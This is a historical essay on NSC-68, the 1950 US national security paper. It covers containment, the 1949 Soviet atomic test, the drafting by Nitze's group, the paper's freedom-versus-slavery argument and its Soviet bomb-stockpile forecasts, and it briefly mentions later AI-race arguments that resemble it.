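# NSC-68 and the Case for American Superiority, from the 1950 Buildup to the AI Race

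## The United States and the Soviet Union in early 1950

NSC-68 is a policy paper that the US State and Defense Departments sent to President Harry Truman on 7 April 1950. Its full title is "United States Objectives and Programs for National Security", and its short name is its number in the files of the National Security Council (NSC), the group of senior officials that advises the president on foreign and military policy. NSC-68 described the Cold War as a conflict between a free society and a slave society, and recommended a rapid buildup of the West's political, economic and military strength. Truman held back at first, then approved its conclusions in September 1950, three months after the Korean War began. The government kept the text secret until 1975. NSC-68 set the main lines of American strategy for much of the Cold War. Since 2024, several arguments that the United States must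 stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence have resembled it, one of them intentionally.

### Containment

NSC-68 was meant to strengthen containment, the policy of blocking further Soviet expansion by means short of war until Soviet behaviour changed. George Kennan, the second-ranking diplomat at the US embassy in Moscow, laid the foundations of that policy in a cable of February 1946. In this "Long Telegram", which the National Security Archive reproduces, Kennan described a Soviet leadership that believed it could never reach a permanent settlement with the United States. He was still fairly hopeful, because he thought the Soviet government had no fixed plan, took no unnecessary risks and usually withdrew when it met strong resistance. He also judged it much weaker than the West as a whole, and wrote that nobody knew how well it would survive Stalin's death. Kennan therefore thought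 the United States could handle the problem without a general war, provided the West held together and American society stayed healthy.

Kennan (1947) introduced the word "containment" a year later in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, an article he signed only as "X". He argued that Marxist theory left the Soviet leaders in no hurry. They expected capitalism to fall eventually, so they could retreat and wait. American policy therefore had to be a "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment". If the West contained the Soviet Union for ten to fifteen years, he thought, an exhausted population, a lopsided economy and a struggle over the succession might produce "either the break-up or the mellowing of Soviet power". Kennan also warned against threats and bluster, because a government that has staked its prestige may be unable to yield even when it wants to.

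The term "counter-force" in Kennan's article caused trouble for decades. He wanted the West to apply it wherever the Soviets pushed, but he did not explain whether he meant armies. In 1967 he said he had meant "the political containment of a political threat". Some scholars suspect him of rewriting his past, according to American Foreign Relations' *Containment*.

His work in government mostly bears him out. In 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall put Kennan in charge of the new Policy Planning Staff, the State Department's office for long-range planning. The historian Leffler (2006) recounts in *Remembering George Kennan* that Kennan treated the Soviet threat there as political and ideological, and gave priority to reconstructing Western Europe and rebuilding western Germany and Japan. He also ranked American interests, counting five areas of the world as vital, one of them already communist.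 According to Time's *Swing of the Pendulum*, his main aim was to keep the other four out of communist hands. Military strength had a place in this scheme, but the object was to negotiate and compromise. Leffler does find a large gap in Kennan's early analysis. Kennan dismissed Soviet fears as neurotic, even though the Soviet Union had just lost 27 million people and Stalin talked constantly of a German revival.

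Containment became formal policy in November 1948 with NSC 20/4, a paper that grew out of a dispute over the military budget. Truman had told his first defense secretary, James Forrestal, to plan for no more than $15 billion. When the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in June 1948, Forrestal doubted that this was enough and asked for a statement of the country's objectives and the risks it faced. Kennan's staff drafted most of the paper. Drew (1994) prints it in full in *NSC-68*, a collection of the main documents.

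NSC-68 was not the first paper to claim that the Soviet leaders ultimately wanted to dominate the world. Kennan's staff had already made that claim. They had also estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and that by 1955 at the latest the Soviets could probably make serious air attacks on the United States with atomic weapons. But the staff distinguished Soviet capabilities from Soviet intentions. They judged that Moscow was probably not planning a deliberate war, and that the continuing danger was a miscalculation by either side.

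NSC 20/4 derived two objectives from this. The United States should reduce Soviet power and influence until they no longer threatened other countries' peace and independence, and it should bring about a basic change in how the Soviet government behaved abroad. In peacetime that meant encouraging the countries of Eastern Europe to become independent of Moscow, strengthening friendly nations, and keeping armed forces at a level the country could sustain for as long as necessary. NSC 20/4 did not estimate what this would cost, but it listed "excessive" spending on arms as a danger to the United States, along with inadequate spending.

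### The budget ceiling and the shocks of 1949

Truman saw no reason in NSC 20/4 to spend more. A week after Truman approved it, Forrestal asked for $16.9 billion, a compromise between the $23 billion that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) wanted and the president's limit of $14.4 billion. Truman refused. He had just won an election on a promise to expand health insurance and civil rights while balancing the budget. Cornell University Press' *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the official Paul Nitze, says this programme relied on the hope that European recovery and the American monopoly of the atomic bomb would make large-scale rearmament unnecessary. Forrestal resigned in March 1949. His successor, Louis Johnson, was a Democratic politician who hoped to follow Truman as president and promised to hold military spending to about $13 billion a year. Truman proposed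 the same amount for the fiscal year 1951, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*.

The American atomic monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Truman announced the test on 23 September. The timing troubled officials more than the test itself because, as Drew notes, most estimates had the monopoly lasting up to three more years.

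The Soviet atomic explosion upset the American defence budget because the West relied on the threat of American atomic bombs to deter the Soviet Union's far larger ground forces in Europe. On 11 October Nitze, Kennan and Secretary of State Dean Acheson discussed whether that threat still worked, since a United States that feared atomic retaliation might hesitate to use its own bombs against a conventional invasion. In that case, Nitze said, conventional arms mattered more than before, and the countries of Western Europe might have to devote 20 per cent of their economies to defence instead of 5 per cent. Acheson reminded him that they had to judge by what peoples and governments would do rather than by what they could do.

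On 1 October 1949, Mao Zedong declared victory in the Chinese civil war, and the defeated Nationalists withdrew to Taiwan. Americans argued bitterly over who had "lost" China, and in February 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy alleged that 205 communists were working in the State Department. The Soviet bomb had not caused Mao's victory, but the Cornell University Press biography argues, plausibly, that nobody in government at the time could have thought about the two events separately.

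### The hydrogen bomb and the January directive

The Soviet test also forced a decision about a much more powerful weapon, the thermonuclear or hydrogen bomb. The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki were fission bombs, which release energy by splitting heavy atoms of uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen bomb adds fusion, the joining of light atoms such as deuterium and tritium, which are heavy forms of hydrogen. Fusion needs enormous heat, so a fission bomb serves as the trigger. In the Atomic Archive's *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission quoted earlier advice from government scientists that this could multiply the energy of an explosion by a thousand or more. The first American device, exploded in November 1952, came close to that estimate, with roughly 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. *This Day In History* puts it at 10.4 megatons.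 In 1949, though, nobody knew whether a hydrogen bomb would work, and Nitze put the chances at 50 per cent.

Some of the best-informed people in the country opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I.I. Rabi, in a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum, called it a weapon whose practical effect was "almost one of genocide". Kennan and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, warned that the Soviets would have no choice but to build one in return. Nitze assumed that the Soviets were already working on it, and he wanted the burden of proof to fall on anyone who saw no advantage in having it. He was right about the Soviet work. By his later account, the Soviet programme had begun three months before Truman's decision, though he could not have known that at the time. The Cornell University Press biography also finds that the American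 decision did not start the Soviet programme.

In November 1949 Truman gave the question of the hydrogen bomb to a committee of three: Acheson, Johnson and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. They met him on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build one, they said yes, and that settled the matter. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said that work on all atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan to put atomic materials and plants under an international authority. According to *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, a later memorandum by the acting defense secretary, Foster, Truman also ordered work on the weapon's design and means of delivery to proceed alongside tests of whether a thermonuclear reaction was possible. Nitze later understated the decision by describing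 it as permission for the tests alone.

The order that led to NSC-68 went out the same day. In recommending it, the president's advisers had warned, as the National Security Council's *NSC 68* repeats on its first page, that a programme to find out whether the bomb was feasible might prejudge the more fundamental decisions that would follow a successful test, such as whether to stockpile the weapon. Truman therefore directed Acheson and Johnson to carry out "a reexamination of our objectives in peace and war" and of the effect of those objectives on strategic plans, but he did not ask for a new military budget. The review was to take into account that the Soviet Union probably had fission bombs and might acquire thermonuclear ones.

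### Acheson, Nitze and the drafting of the paper

Acheson, a Washington lawyer, succeeded Marshall as secretary of state in January 1949, and Kennan's influence faded under him. Langbart (2019), in *George Kennan Says Farewell to the Policy Planning Staff, 1950*, writes that Kennan realized that his ideas differed from Acheson's and that his staff was losing influence. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) cites his defeats over the division of Germany and the hydrogen bomb, and his suspicion that Acheson valued him mainly as a resident dissenter. Kennan chose to resign, but Acheson persuaded him to stay in government. He stepped down as head of the planning staff on 31 December 1949 and remained as an adviser with the title of counselor.

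Nitze took over the next day. Kennan had made him deputy director the previous August, expecting Nitze to succeed him. Nitze was a former Wall Street banker who had worked on the wartime survey of bombing in Japan and had then calculated what each country needed under the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. Acheson had blocked Kennan's attempt to hire him in 1947, saying Nitze was "a Wall Street operator" and no long-range thinker. Nitze's staff work over the next two years, some of it on the founding of NATO, seems to have changed Acheson's mind. Nitze firmly believed that American weakness had invited the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and he saw nothing wrong with the United States possessing overwhelming strength. Acheson told him to base his advice on national security alone and said that he and the president would handle Congress and public opinion.

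The drafting team called itself the State–Defense Policy Review Group and first met on 8 February 1950. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* says it had ten members, and the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the State–Defense Policy Review Group* (1950) lists ten officials for 27 February. Nitze led four colleagues from the State Department. Four men came from the Defense side, including James Burns, a retired general who served as Johnson's go-between, and Truman Landon, an Air Force general who represented the Joint Chiefs. The tenth member was James Lay, the NSC's executive secretary. Nitze's planners did much of the writing, and the chapter on NSC-68 in Cornell University Press' *America's Cold Warrior* singles out John Paton Davies, a China specialist, and Louis Halle, an academic. Nitze never claimed to be the sole author. A draft was circulating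 by 23 February.

The group also showed its drafts to outsiders. Oppenheimer read most of the paper on 27 February and agreed with its main conclusion, that the United States could not honestly avoid a greater effort. But he thought the drafters were less than candid about how much one kind of military strength differs from another, and he asked whether they were so sure that they were comparing "jet black and pure white". Nitze replied that he did not think they had given that impression. Other consultants raised what scholars now call the security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes for its own safety look like a threat to its rival. This did not persuade Nitze, who believed that Soviet risk-taking had begun when the United States disbanded most of its forces in 1945. He also never fully satisfied Kennan, who thought the drafts exaggerated the Soviet appetite for expansion.

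The Pentagon resisted more strongly, over money. Johnson suspected the State Department and the armed services of conspiring to break his $13 billion ceiling, and he ordered all contact between them to go through his office. Nitze recalled in a 1993 lecture, which Drew reprints, that the senior officers had heard the figure so often that they could not imagine an increase of more than $5 billion. At first they asked for little more than a few air groups, a couple of divisions and some ships. Landon changed his mind only after long discussion.

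On 22 March Nitze tried to brief Acheson and Johnson together. Johnson said that he had learned of the draft only that morning, refused to hear its conclusions and stormed out. He eventually signed the paper because, Nitze said, he "knew when he was beaten". By then Acheson, the three service secretaries and each of the Joint Chiefs had endorsed it.

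## The free society and the slave society in NSC-68

NSC-68 begins with a theory of the conflict and comes to weapons only afterwards. Chapter II is about the purpose of the United States, chapter III about the purpose of the Soviet leaders, and chapter IV about why the two must collide. These chapters fill about seven pages in the government edition by Drew. The prose is closer to a sermon than to a staff study, but there is an argument inside it, which goes roughly like this:

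1. The purpose of the United States is to preserve a free society.
2. The Soviet leaders want absolute power, which requires the total submission of everyone under it.
3. The example of free societies threatens that submission.
4. The Soviet leaders must therefore try to destroy free societies.
5. Because only two great powers remain, a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere.

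### The steps of the argument

NSC-68 takes the American purpose from the preamble to the Constitution. It reduces the preamble's six aims, which include justice and the common defence, to one, "to assure the integrity and vitality of our free society". It offers no argument for this purpose and hardly needs one. But it adds that Americans are determined to create conditions in which their system "can live and prosper", and by chapter IV those conditions include the state of the rest of the world.

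Chapter III of NSC-68 describes the Kremlin design, its name for Soviet aims, in two paragraphs. According to NSC-68, the Soviet leaders want above all "to retain and solidify their absolute power" at home and in the areas they already control. But "in the minds of the Soviet leaders", keeping power requires extending it until no effective opposition remains. They must therefore subvert or destroy the governments and societies of the non-Soviet world, and the United States is their principal enemy. The chapter cites no speech, document or event to support this claim about what a few men in Moscow believed.

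Chapter IV of NSC-68 gives the reasons, contrasting "the idea of freedom under a government of laws" with "the idea of slavery under the grim oligarchy of the Kremlin". (Online copies at the Federation of American Scientists and the University of California, San Diego omit the words about freedom, which leaves the sentence meaningless.) According to the chapter, a free society treats each individual as an end in himself. It asks only for the self-restraint that other people's rights require, and it tolerates even those who would use their freedom to destroy it. By slavery, NSC-68 means chiefly the capture of a person's will. It argues that a despot with absolute power cannot accept mere outward obedience, or even Gandhi's non-violence, because people who yield only outwardly may still be loyal to a higher authority. His subjects must come to find the meaning of their lives in serving the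 system, until "the system becomes God".

NSC-68 gave real evidence that the Soviet leaders wanted this kind of control, and this is the best-supported part of its argument. In chapter V it pointed to the iron curtain, the repeated purges and the crimes of the MVD, the ministry that ran much of the police system. It also quoted a book on Soviet law by Andrei Vyshinsky about imposing the state's authority on people's "consciousness". On control abroad, it cited Stalin's statement that Leninist theory and tactics were mandatory for communist parties in every country.

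The next argument in NSC-68 is much weaker. The paper called freedom "the most contagious idea in history" and concluded that a slave society could not tolerate its survival for long. It said this explained the iron curtain and the Soviet Union's economic isolation. Perhaps it did, but an iron curtain also allows a slave society to live with a free world, because it keeps the contagious idea out. To show that the Soviet leaders had to destroy free societies, NSC-68 needed to show that isolation would eventually fail and that the leaders knew it, but it showed neither.

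NSC-68 also insists that the danger runs in one direction. Freedom subverts slavery, it says, "but the converse is not true", so only one side has a motive to eliminate the other. Yet it also says that no value system other than the Soviet one is so capable of exploiting the divisions in American society, and that Soviet ideas have found "a particularly receptive audience in Asia". It also seeks to "hasten the decay of the Soviet system". An official in Moscow could have made much of the same argument against the United States, describing it as the power that could not tolerate its rival's way of life. The best answer would have been that a free society relies on the appeal of its example and limits its use of force, which is why the passage on means is so important.

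NSC-68 supports its claim that a defeat anywhere is a defeat everywhere with a single example, the communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. It admits that the country's resources were already at Soviet disposal, and locates the loss in "the intangible scale of values". It does not explain how such a loss weakens free institutions elsewhere. It also relies on the division of the world between two powers, in which one side's loss looks like the other's gain. Yugoslavia does not fit this picture, because its leader, Tito, had broken with Moscow and remained a communist, as the drafters knew.

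Chapter I of NSC-68 contains a more careful version, warning that any "substantial" further Soviet expansion might make it impossible to assemble a coalition strong enough to resist. On that reasoning, the loss of western Germany would matter far more than the loss of a small, poor state. Kennan's list of five vital areas followed the same logic. The Cornell University Press biography records that Nitze had already tried and failed to replace the list with a global orientation. The "anywhere" principle gave him that orientation but left no way to decide which places mattered less.

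NSC-68 used the stark language of freedom and slavery partly to win Congress and the public over to larger defence budgets, according to the biography. Nitze said in 1953 that only one per cent of the information in the paper was secret. The State Department's record shows that Henry Smyth of the Atomic Energy Commission, a consultant, told the drafting group on 10 March that the paper lacked "a gospel which lends itself to preaching". (Drew's introduction mistakenly attributes the line to Nitze.) Nitze replied that this might suit a presidential speech better. Still, he seems to have believed the argument. In a study he circulated in February to senior State Department officials, who did not need persuading, he wrote that Moscow had already committed itself to defeating the United States.

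### From the Soviet system to Soviet aims

NSC-68 infers what the Soviet leaders wanted abroad from how they ruled at home. Chapter V calls the Kremlin "inescapably militant" because it led a worldwide revolutionary movement, had inherited Russian imperialism, and was a totalitarian dictatorship. The paper concludes that the Kremlin wanted the same thing in countries outside its control as in those it already ruled, and that to such a regime "the most mild and inoffensive free society is an affront".

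This argument has some merit, since the way a government treats its own people is evidence of how it will treat others, and in 1950 Nazi Germany was a fresh memory. But NSC-68 discounted evidence that pointed the other way. It acknowledged that the Soviet Union had so far avoided any "technical breach of the peace", but attributed this to expediency. It saw "traditional Russian caution" in a new form in Soviet strategy, but added that nothing in Soviet theory or practice suggested Moscow would pass up a chance to destroy the United States with one blow. It described the Soviet "peace policy" as a device for dividing the non-communist world. It quoted Soviet doctrine where it suggested a drive for control, yet also held that the doctrine offered "no reliable guide to future actions". By this reasoning, an attack would have confirmed the Kremlin design, while restraint or an offer of peace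 would have shown only that the Kremlin was biding its time. Almost nothing Moscow did could have shown NSC-68 to be wrong, though it could still have been right about Soviet aims, which is a question for later evidence.

There were better ways to test NSC-68's claim that the Kremlin could not tolerate even an inoffensive free society. If the claim was true, the Kremlin should have crushed any free society within easy reach, yet Finland, which had lost a war to the Soviet Union in 1944, still had a freely elected parliament in 1950. Soviet concessions that required a real sacrifice would also have been evidence. By 1953 the National Security Council was judging Soviet peace gestures by how much they conceded, and it left open the possibility that Moscow wanted to relax tensions for its own reasons.

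Charles Bohlen, a Soviet specialist and the State Department's counselor, shared NSC-68's picture of the Soviet system but reached a different forecast, which is the clearest sign that the nature of the system did not settle the question of Soviet aims. In *The Bases of Soviet Action (The General Nature of Future Soviet Actions)*, written for a review of NSC-68 that the NSC ordered in October 1951, he described a totalitarian state that was "unappeasably hostile" to any society it could not control and had no moral scruples about force. He traced Soviet expansion to a wish to push "the edge of freedom" further away, which is close to NSC-68's point about contagion. He also agreed that the Soviets would probably strike if they could cripple the United States without serious risk to themselves.

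But Bohlen thought the leaders cared most about their security at home. Since 1917, he wrote, power had won every time it conflicted with doctrine, and the Soviet state had never made a sacrifice for the world revolution. A major war would strain the economy and the satellite states, encourage defections and strengthen the army at the party's expense. He therefore expected continuous hostility and probing short of general war. He also set four conditions for Soviet armed action against outside territory:

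- Taking the territory would directly and significantly improve the Soviet strategic position.
- The Soviets could bring it under total control.
- Conditions inside it would provide the cover of a revolution or civil war.
- Open force would carry no major risk of a general war with the Soviet Union.

All four conditions had to hold, and even then an attack was not certain. Other officials could check them against events, but could not easily do the same with the Kremlin design. Bohlen also thought Soviet actions would depend in large part on American conduct, whereas NSC-68 attributed Soviet hostility almost entirely to the Soviet system.

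The word "design" may also suggest more planning than some of Nitze's colleagues believed in. *A Theoretical Examination of Future Soviet Action*, a 1951 Policy Planning Staff memorandum by Ferguson and Robert Tufts, granted that the Soviet leadership had no fixed timetable or master plan. Tufts had sat in on the drafting of NSC-68. If the memorandum was right, the design was a general direction, and Washington could not use it to predict when or where an attack would come.

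### The Russian people and their rulers

NSC-68 counted the Russian people among the Kremlin's victims, and this shaped the war aims it proposed. If war came, the United States should seek an international order in which free institutions could flourish and the Russians could work out their own future. It should not demand the unconditional surrender it had required of Germany and Japan, subjugate the Russians or strip them of their industry, because that would unite them behind "the regime which enslaves them". Smyth particularly liked the idea that American objectives should be the same in war as in peace.

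In peacetime, NSC-68 called for both blocking Soviet expansion and bringing about a "fundamental change in the nature of the Soviet system", as far as possible through forces inside Soviet society. Chapter V listed the weaknesses that might produce this change. The regime depended on coercion to survive, nationalism threatened Soviet control of the satellites, and nobody knew how power would pass to Stalin's successor. The regime also needed constant crisis and expansion, so if a superior force halted it, "the seeds of decay" would begin to grow.

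Kennan had hoped for much of this in 1947, and NSC 20/4 had already set the goal. Kennan had counted on patient resistance to bring about the change. NSC-68 instead argued that Soviet weaknesses would stay "largely inoperative" until the Kremlin met "clearly superior counter-force", which had to be spiritual as well as material. On 27 February, General Burns asked Oppenheimer whether communism carried the seeds of its own destruction. According to the State Department's record, Oppenheimer answered that it probably did, but he doubted that it would collapse before a war came.

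The drafters knew less about the Russian people than their confidence suggests. Oppenheimer wondered whether an average Soviet citizen would recognise the picture in the drafts. Chester Barnard, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, thought that Russians exchanged more news informally than the paper allowed. Nitze conceded that the draft tended to overestimate Russian strengths and underestimate Russian weaknesses, and said the group was rewriting chapter V for that reason. Yet his February study had reported that the Communist Party's prestige among Russians had apparently risen. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea of a population held down by force alone, and it made an alliance with the Russian people against their government look less likely.

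NSC-68 is also somewhat unclear about what would have counted as success. It says that the crisis would not lastingly abate until the Soviet system changed, which follows from its theory that the system caused the hostility. It also says that the Soviet Union might accept "coexistence on tolerable terms" without giving up its design, and calls this an immediate objective. On the paper's own premises, such coexistence could be little more than a truce. The truce may have been meant as a first stage, but NSC-68 does not say how American officials could tell a truce that was leading to change from one that was only giving the Kremlin time.

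Llewellyn Thompson, another Soviet specialist in the State Department, preferred the hope of gradual change to the military conclusions. In *Draft report to the President and the State–Defense Staff study*, he complained that the conclusions did "not appear to flow logically" from the analysis. He endorsed a sentence in the draft about creating conditions in the free world to which the Kremlin would "accommodate itself", gradually withdrawing and changing its policies. But he suspected that this called for better use of existing resources and no very great increase in spending. His objection has some force, because someone could accept everything in chapters II to IV about freedom and slavery and still need a separate argument for a large military buildup.

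### Force as a last resort

Chapter IV ends with the methods a free society may use, and it sets two standards that are hard to reconcile. The first is strict. NSC-68 calls compulsion the negation of freedom, except when it enforces rights that everyone shares. A free society may therefore use force only as a last resort, when some of its members threaten the basic rights of others or when another society tries to impose its will on it. The need must be "clear and compelling", and the overwhelming majority must accept the act as an unavoidable exception. Otherwise a free people may not recover from it. NSC-68 says the Kremlin could choose whatever worked, but "we have no such freedom of choice".

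About a page later, NSC-68 gave much of that freedom back. It said the integrity of the American system would survive any measures, "covert or overt, violent or non-violent", that served to frustrate the Kremlin design, as long as they were "appropriately calculated to that end" and not "so excessive or misdirected as to make us enemies of the people".

The exception for a society under attack could justify both passages. But NSC-68 holds that the Kremlin is always trying to impose its will on free societies, so the exception would always apply, and a last resort would become something close to a standing permission. The strict standard requires officials to show that force is necessary and that the public accepts it, while the looser one requires them to show that a measure will work and will not turn the Russian people against the United States. The two standards conflict over covert action,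 because a majority cannot approve an operation it has never heard of.

The looser standard still had limits. NSC-68 ruled out avoidable steps towards a war of annihilation and said it might be wise to keep a limited war limited. It quoted number 28 of the *Federalist*, the essays written in support of the Constitution in 1787 and 1788: "The means to be employed must be proportioned to the extent of the mischief." The line was originally about using federal troops against insurrections at home, and NSC-68 applied it to a possible world war.

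The promise to spare the Russian people was hardest to reconcile with nuclear weapons. Smyth told the group about a forthcoming article in *Scientific American* which argued that Americans disliked communists' means more than their professed ends, and which raised the hydrogen bomb as an American means. Robert LeBaron, the defense secretary's adviser on atomic energy, saw a great difference between communist mistreatment of a prisoner and the use of such a bomb after a declaration of war. Nitze thought it was not so simple, because for the Russian people the difference between conventional and hydrogen bombs might be more than a matter of degree.

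At the same meeting he described a danger that the passage on "any measures" leaves out. If both sides kept building up their forces, he said, Americans might "lose most of our freedoms through the gradual creation of a garrison state". This could happen even if every measure were correctly aimed at the Kremlin. To avoid it, he wanted to pursue strength and agreement with the Soviets at the same time.

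## The threat estimate and the demand for superior power

NSC-68 makes its separate argument for a military buildup in chapters V to IX, and much of that argument depends on numbers. It described the Soviet Union as a mortal danger even though the Soviet Union was by far the poorer country. It argued that a poor country which has already turned its economy towards war can threaten a rich one that has not, at least for a few years, and that might be long enough if the poor country has atomic bombs.

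### A poorer rival that had already mobilised

Chapter V of NSC-68, which Drew prints in full, puts American output in 1949 at $250 billion and Soviet output at $65 billion, roughly four to one. The United States produced nearly four times as much steel, almost six times as much electricity and eight times as much crude oil. Adding the European members of NATO to the American total and the Soviet satellites to the Soviet total gives $334 billion against $86 billion. NSC-68 notes that even this comparison favored the Soviet side, because it left out Canada and used Soviet production targets for 1950, which were probably higher than actual output.

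NSC-68 expressed concern about how each country used its output. In 1949 the Soviet Union put 13.8 per cent of its resources into defence and 25.4 per cent into investment, much of it in industries that would support a war. The American figures were 6.5 and 13.6 per cent, and little of the investment was in such industries. NSC-68 judged that the Soviet economy was near its limit. In an emergency, the Soviet Union could raise the combined share for arms and investment from nearly 40 per cent to about 50. The United States could put more than half its output into arms and foreign aid, five or six times what it was then spending on them. At 1949 levels of output, that would be at least $125 billion a year, compared with about $33 billion for Soviet arms and investment combined.

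The American economy also had slack. About 4.75 million people were out of work in March 1950, and NSC-68 said that output could soon reach $300 billion. The increase would have equalled about three-quarters of total Soviet output.

In a long war, the United States could expect to outproduce its enemy several times over, but NSC-68 expressed doubt that it would have the time. The paper estimated that in peacetime the country needed two to three years to add materially to its military power. It also noted that the winners of both world wars had not been ready enough to prevent war, although they were strong enough to win. As long as the Soviet Union was mobilised and the United States was not, it said, the greater American capabilities were "inoperative in the struggle for power".

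This is a reasonable argument, but the percentages make Soviet defence spending look bigger than it was. NSC-68 gives the shares and the totals but does not multiply them. American defence spending was 6.5 per cent of $250 billion, or about $16 billion, and Soviet defence spending was 13.8 per cent of $65 billion, or about $9 billion. The United States was therefore already outspending the Soviet Union by nearly two to one. Including allies does not change the ratio much, since by the same method the European members of NATO spent about $4 billion and the satellites less than $1 billion.

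NSC-68 answers this in a parenthesis in chapter IX. It says the Soviet Union got considerably more "fighting value" for each dollar than the United States did, mainly because its soldiers and civilians lived so poorly. That is sound in principle, since a government that pays and feeds its soldiers badly can afford more of them. But NSC-68 does not say how much more fighting value the Soviet Union got. A dollar of Soviet spending had to buy about 1.8 times as much as an American one for the two efforts to be equal, and more than that for the Soviet effort to be larger. The Soviet Union may well have had such an advantage in infantry, but it is harder to believe that it had one in long-range bombers.

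Quantities of materials are better evidence, because a ton of steel is much the same in either country. NSC-68 reports that the Soviet armed forces used nearly twice as much steel as the American forces, and 8 to 26 per cent more aluminium. It does not make the same comparison for oil, but it gives the figures needed to do so. The United States used 5.6 per cent of its crude oil for military purposes, or about 15 million tons, and the Soviet Union used 18.5 per cent, or about 6 million tons. The Soviet Union therefore led in some of the materials needed to equip an army, but was well behind in the fuel that an air force and a navy consume.

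The Soviet advantage in ready land forces in Europe seemed overwhelming. The Joint Chiefs believed that in 1950 the Soviet Union and its satellites could overrun Western Europe, except perhaps Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia, while driving towards the oil of the Middle East and attacking Britain from the air. NSC-68 estimated that, on current programmes, Western European countries would probably be unable to resist effectively even by 1960. According to the State Department record of 27 February, Nitze told Oppenheimer that reasonable conventional arms for Western Europe might cost $40 billion and would still produce only about sixty divisions, against more than 200 Soviet divisions, a count that later evidence sharply reduced. NSC-68 nonetheless judged that Moscow probably did not yet consider its forces sufficient for a war involving the United States.

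### The stockpile forecast and the critical date

NSC-68 expected Soviet atomic bombs to remove that restraint. It took its forecast of the Soviet stockpile from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and said that the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission all accepted it. For planning, it assumed that 40 to 60 per cent of the bombs the Soviets sent would reach their targets. The last column of the table applies that rate to each year.

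| Date | Soviet bombs forecast | Bombs on target at 40–60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1950 | 10–20 | 4–12 |
| Mid-1951 | 25–45 | 10–27 |
| Mid-1952 | 45–90 | 18–54 |
| Mid-1953 | 70–135 | 28–81 |
| Mid-1954 | 200 | 80–120 |

A stockpile of 200 bombs would therefore put about 100 on American targets, which the drafters judged "would seriously damage this country". They called the day when the Soviet Union had 200 bombs a "critical date" for the United States, and the forecast put it in mid-1954. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

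- Soviet plants would produce 200 bombs by then.
- About half of the bombs would reach their targets.
- The attack would come as a surprise.
- The United States and its allies would have no better defences than they had already planned.

NSC-68 is fairly frank about the uncertainty in its bomb forecast and its delivery rate. The forecast relied on "incomplete coverage" of Soviet activities and counted only the plants that American intelligence knew of or could deduce. If there were others, the estimate was dangerously low, and if the Soviets ran into difficulties, it was too high. On the delivery rate, NSC-68 admits that there was no evaluated estimate of Soviet accuracy, only a belief that it was worse than American accuracy. The paper is more confident about aircraft, since the Soviet Union already had more bombers able to carry an atomic bomb than it had atomic bombs.

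The figure for mid-1954 was less certain than it looks in NSC-68, where it is the only entry without a range. The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* is dated 6 April 1950, the day before NSC-68 went to Truman. It gives the same ranges up to mid-1953, but 120 to 200 bombs for mid-1954. The CIA wrote that nobody could make a well-founded estimate beyond 1953. It offered the 1954 range for planning purposes, assuming that Soviet plant capacity might grow by about half after 1952, and expected the stockpile to reach 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955.

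NSC-68's figures thus match the top of the CIA's range and the earliest of its dates. The paper may rest on a different estimate, and a planner who fears a surprise attack has some reason to use the high figure. But with 120 bombs, the same arithmetic puts only 48 to 72 on target, and the critical date could come eighteen months later.

The CIA paper also reports what the American armed services thought various numbers of bombs would do. Between 10 and 50 on target would kill or injure more than a million people, hamper mobilisation and delay American retaliation. Between 50 and 125 would prevent the United States from launching an atomic offensive immediately. Up to 200 could cause more than ten million casualties, cut military production by 30 to 50 per cent and perhaps decide whether the country could still wage offensive war. The 100 bombs in NSC-68 fall in the middle of this scale, well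 short of a decisive blow. If half the bombs were delivered, putting 200 on target would take a stockpile of 400, double the forecast for 1954. NSC-68 predicts serious damage within four years, but says only that in time a decisive first attack "cannot be excluded".

NSC 20/4 had dated the danger to 1955 at the latest, and NSC-68 did not move that date far. Its final pages describe the threat as more immediate than earlier estimates had supposed, but they put the danger of a heavy surprise attack "within the next four or five years", which means 1954 or 1955, about a year earlier at most. The bigger change was that the Soviet Union now had an atomic bomb.

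Many later readers thought NSC-68 predicted war in 1954, which Nitze called a misconception in the 1993 lecture that Drew reprints. He said the drafters did not believe Moscow had set a date for an attack, and that 1954 was a year of increased danger, when the Soviet Union would have enough bombs and aircraft to deter the United States from starting an intercontinental atomic war. The text of NSC-68 supports him about the date, but it deals mainly with a different danger. It describes a Soviet stockpile large enough for a first strike on the United States, and the same stockpile could also have the deterrent effect that Nitze described.

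The critical date was also conditional. It marked when disaster might become possible if American programmes stayed as they were, and better defences would postpone it. NSC-68 made it the immediate goal of the buildup to have the date "pushed into the future" so that Soviet policy had time to change.

### Why two arsenals might lead to war

NSC-68 warns in chapter VIII that two large atomic arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war" if a surprise attack offered a large enough advantage. American retaliation depended on bombers, and some of their most useful bases were in Britain. As the Soviet stockpile grew, Moscow would be better able to hit those bases. Once Soviet leaders calculated that a sudden blow could cancel the American lead in atomic weapons and leave them decisively ahead, they might be tempted to strike.

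NSC-68 expected the temptation to strike first to fall almost entirely on the Soviet side. A police state could prepare an attack in secret and decide on it quickly. The United States could go to war only in response to clear aggression, under NSC-68's rule that force was a last resort. On 27 February, Nitze suggested to Oppenheimer that there might be a rough balance for the moment, since moral restraint held back the United States and a small number of bombs held back the Soviet Union. A larger Soviet stockpile would upset that balance.

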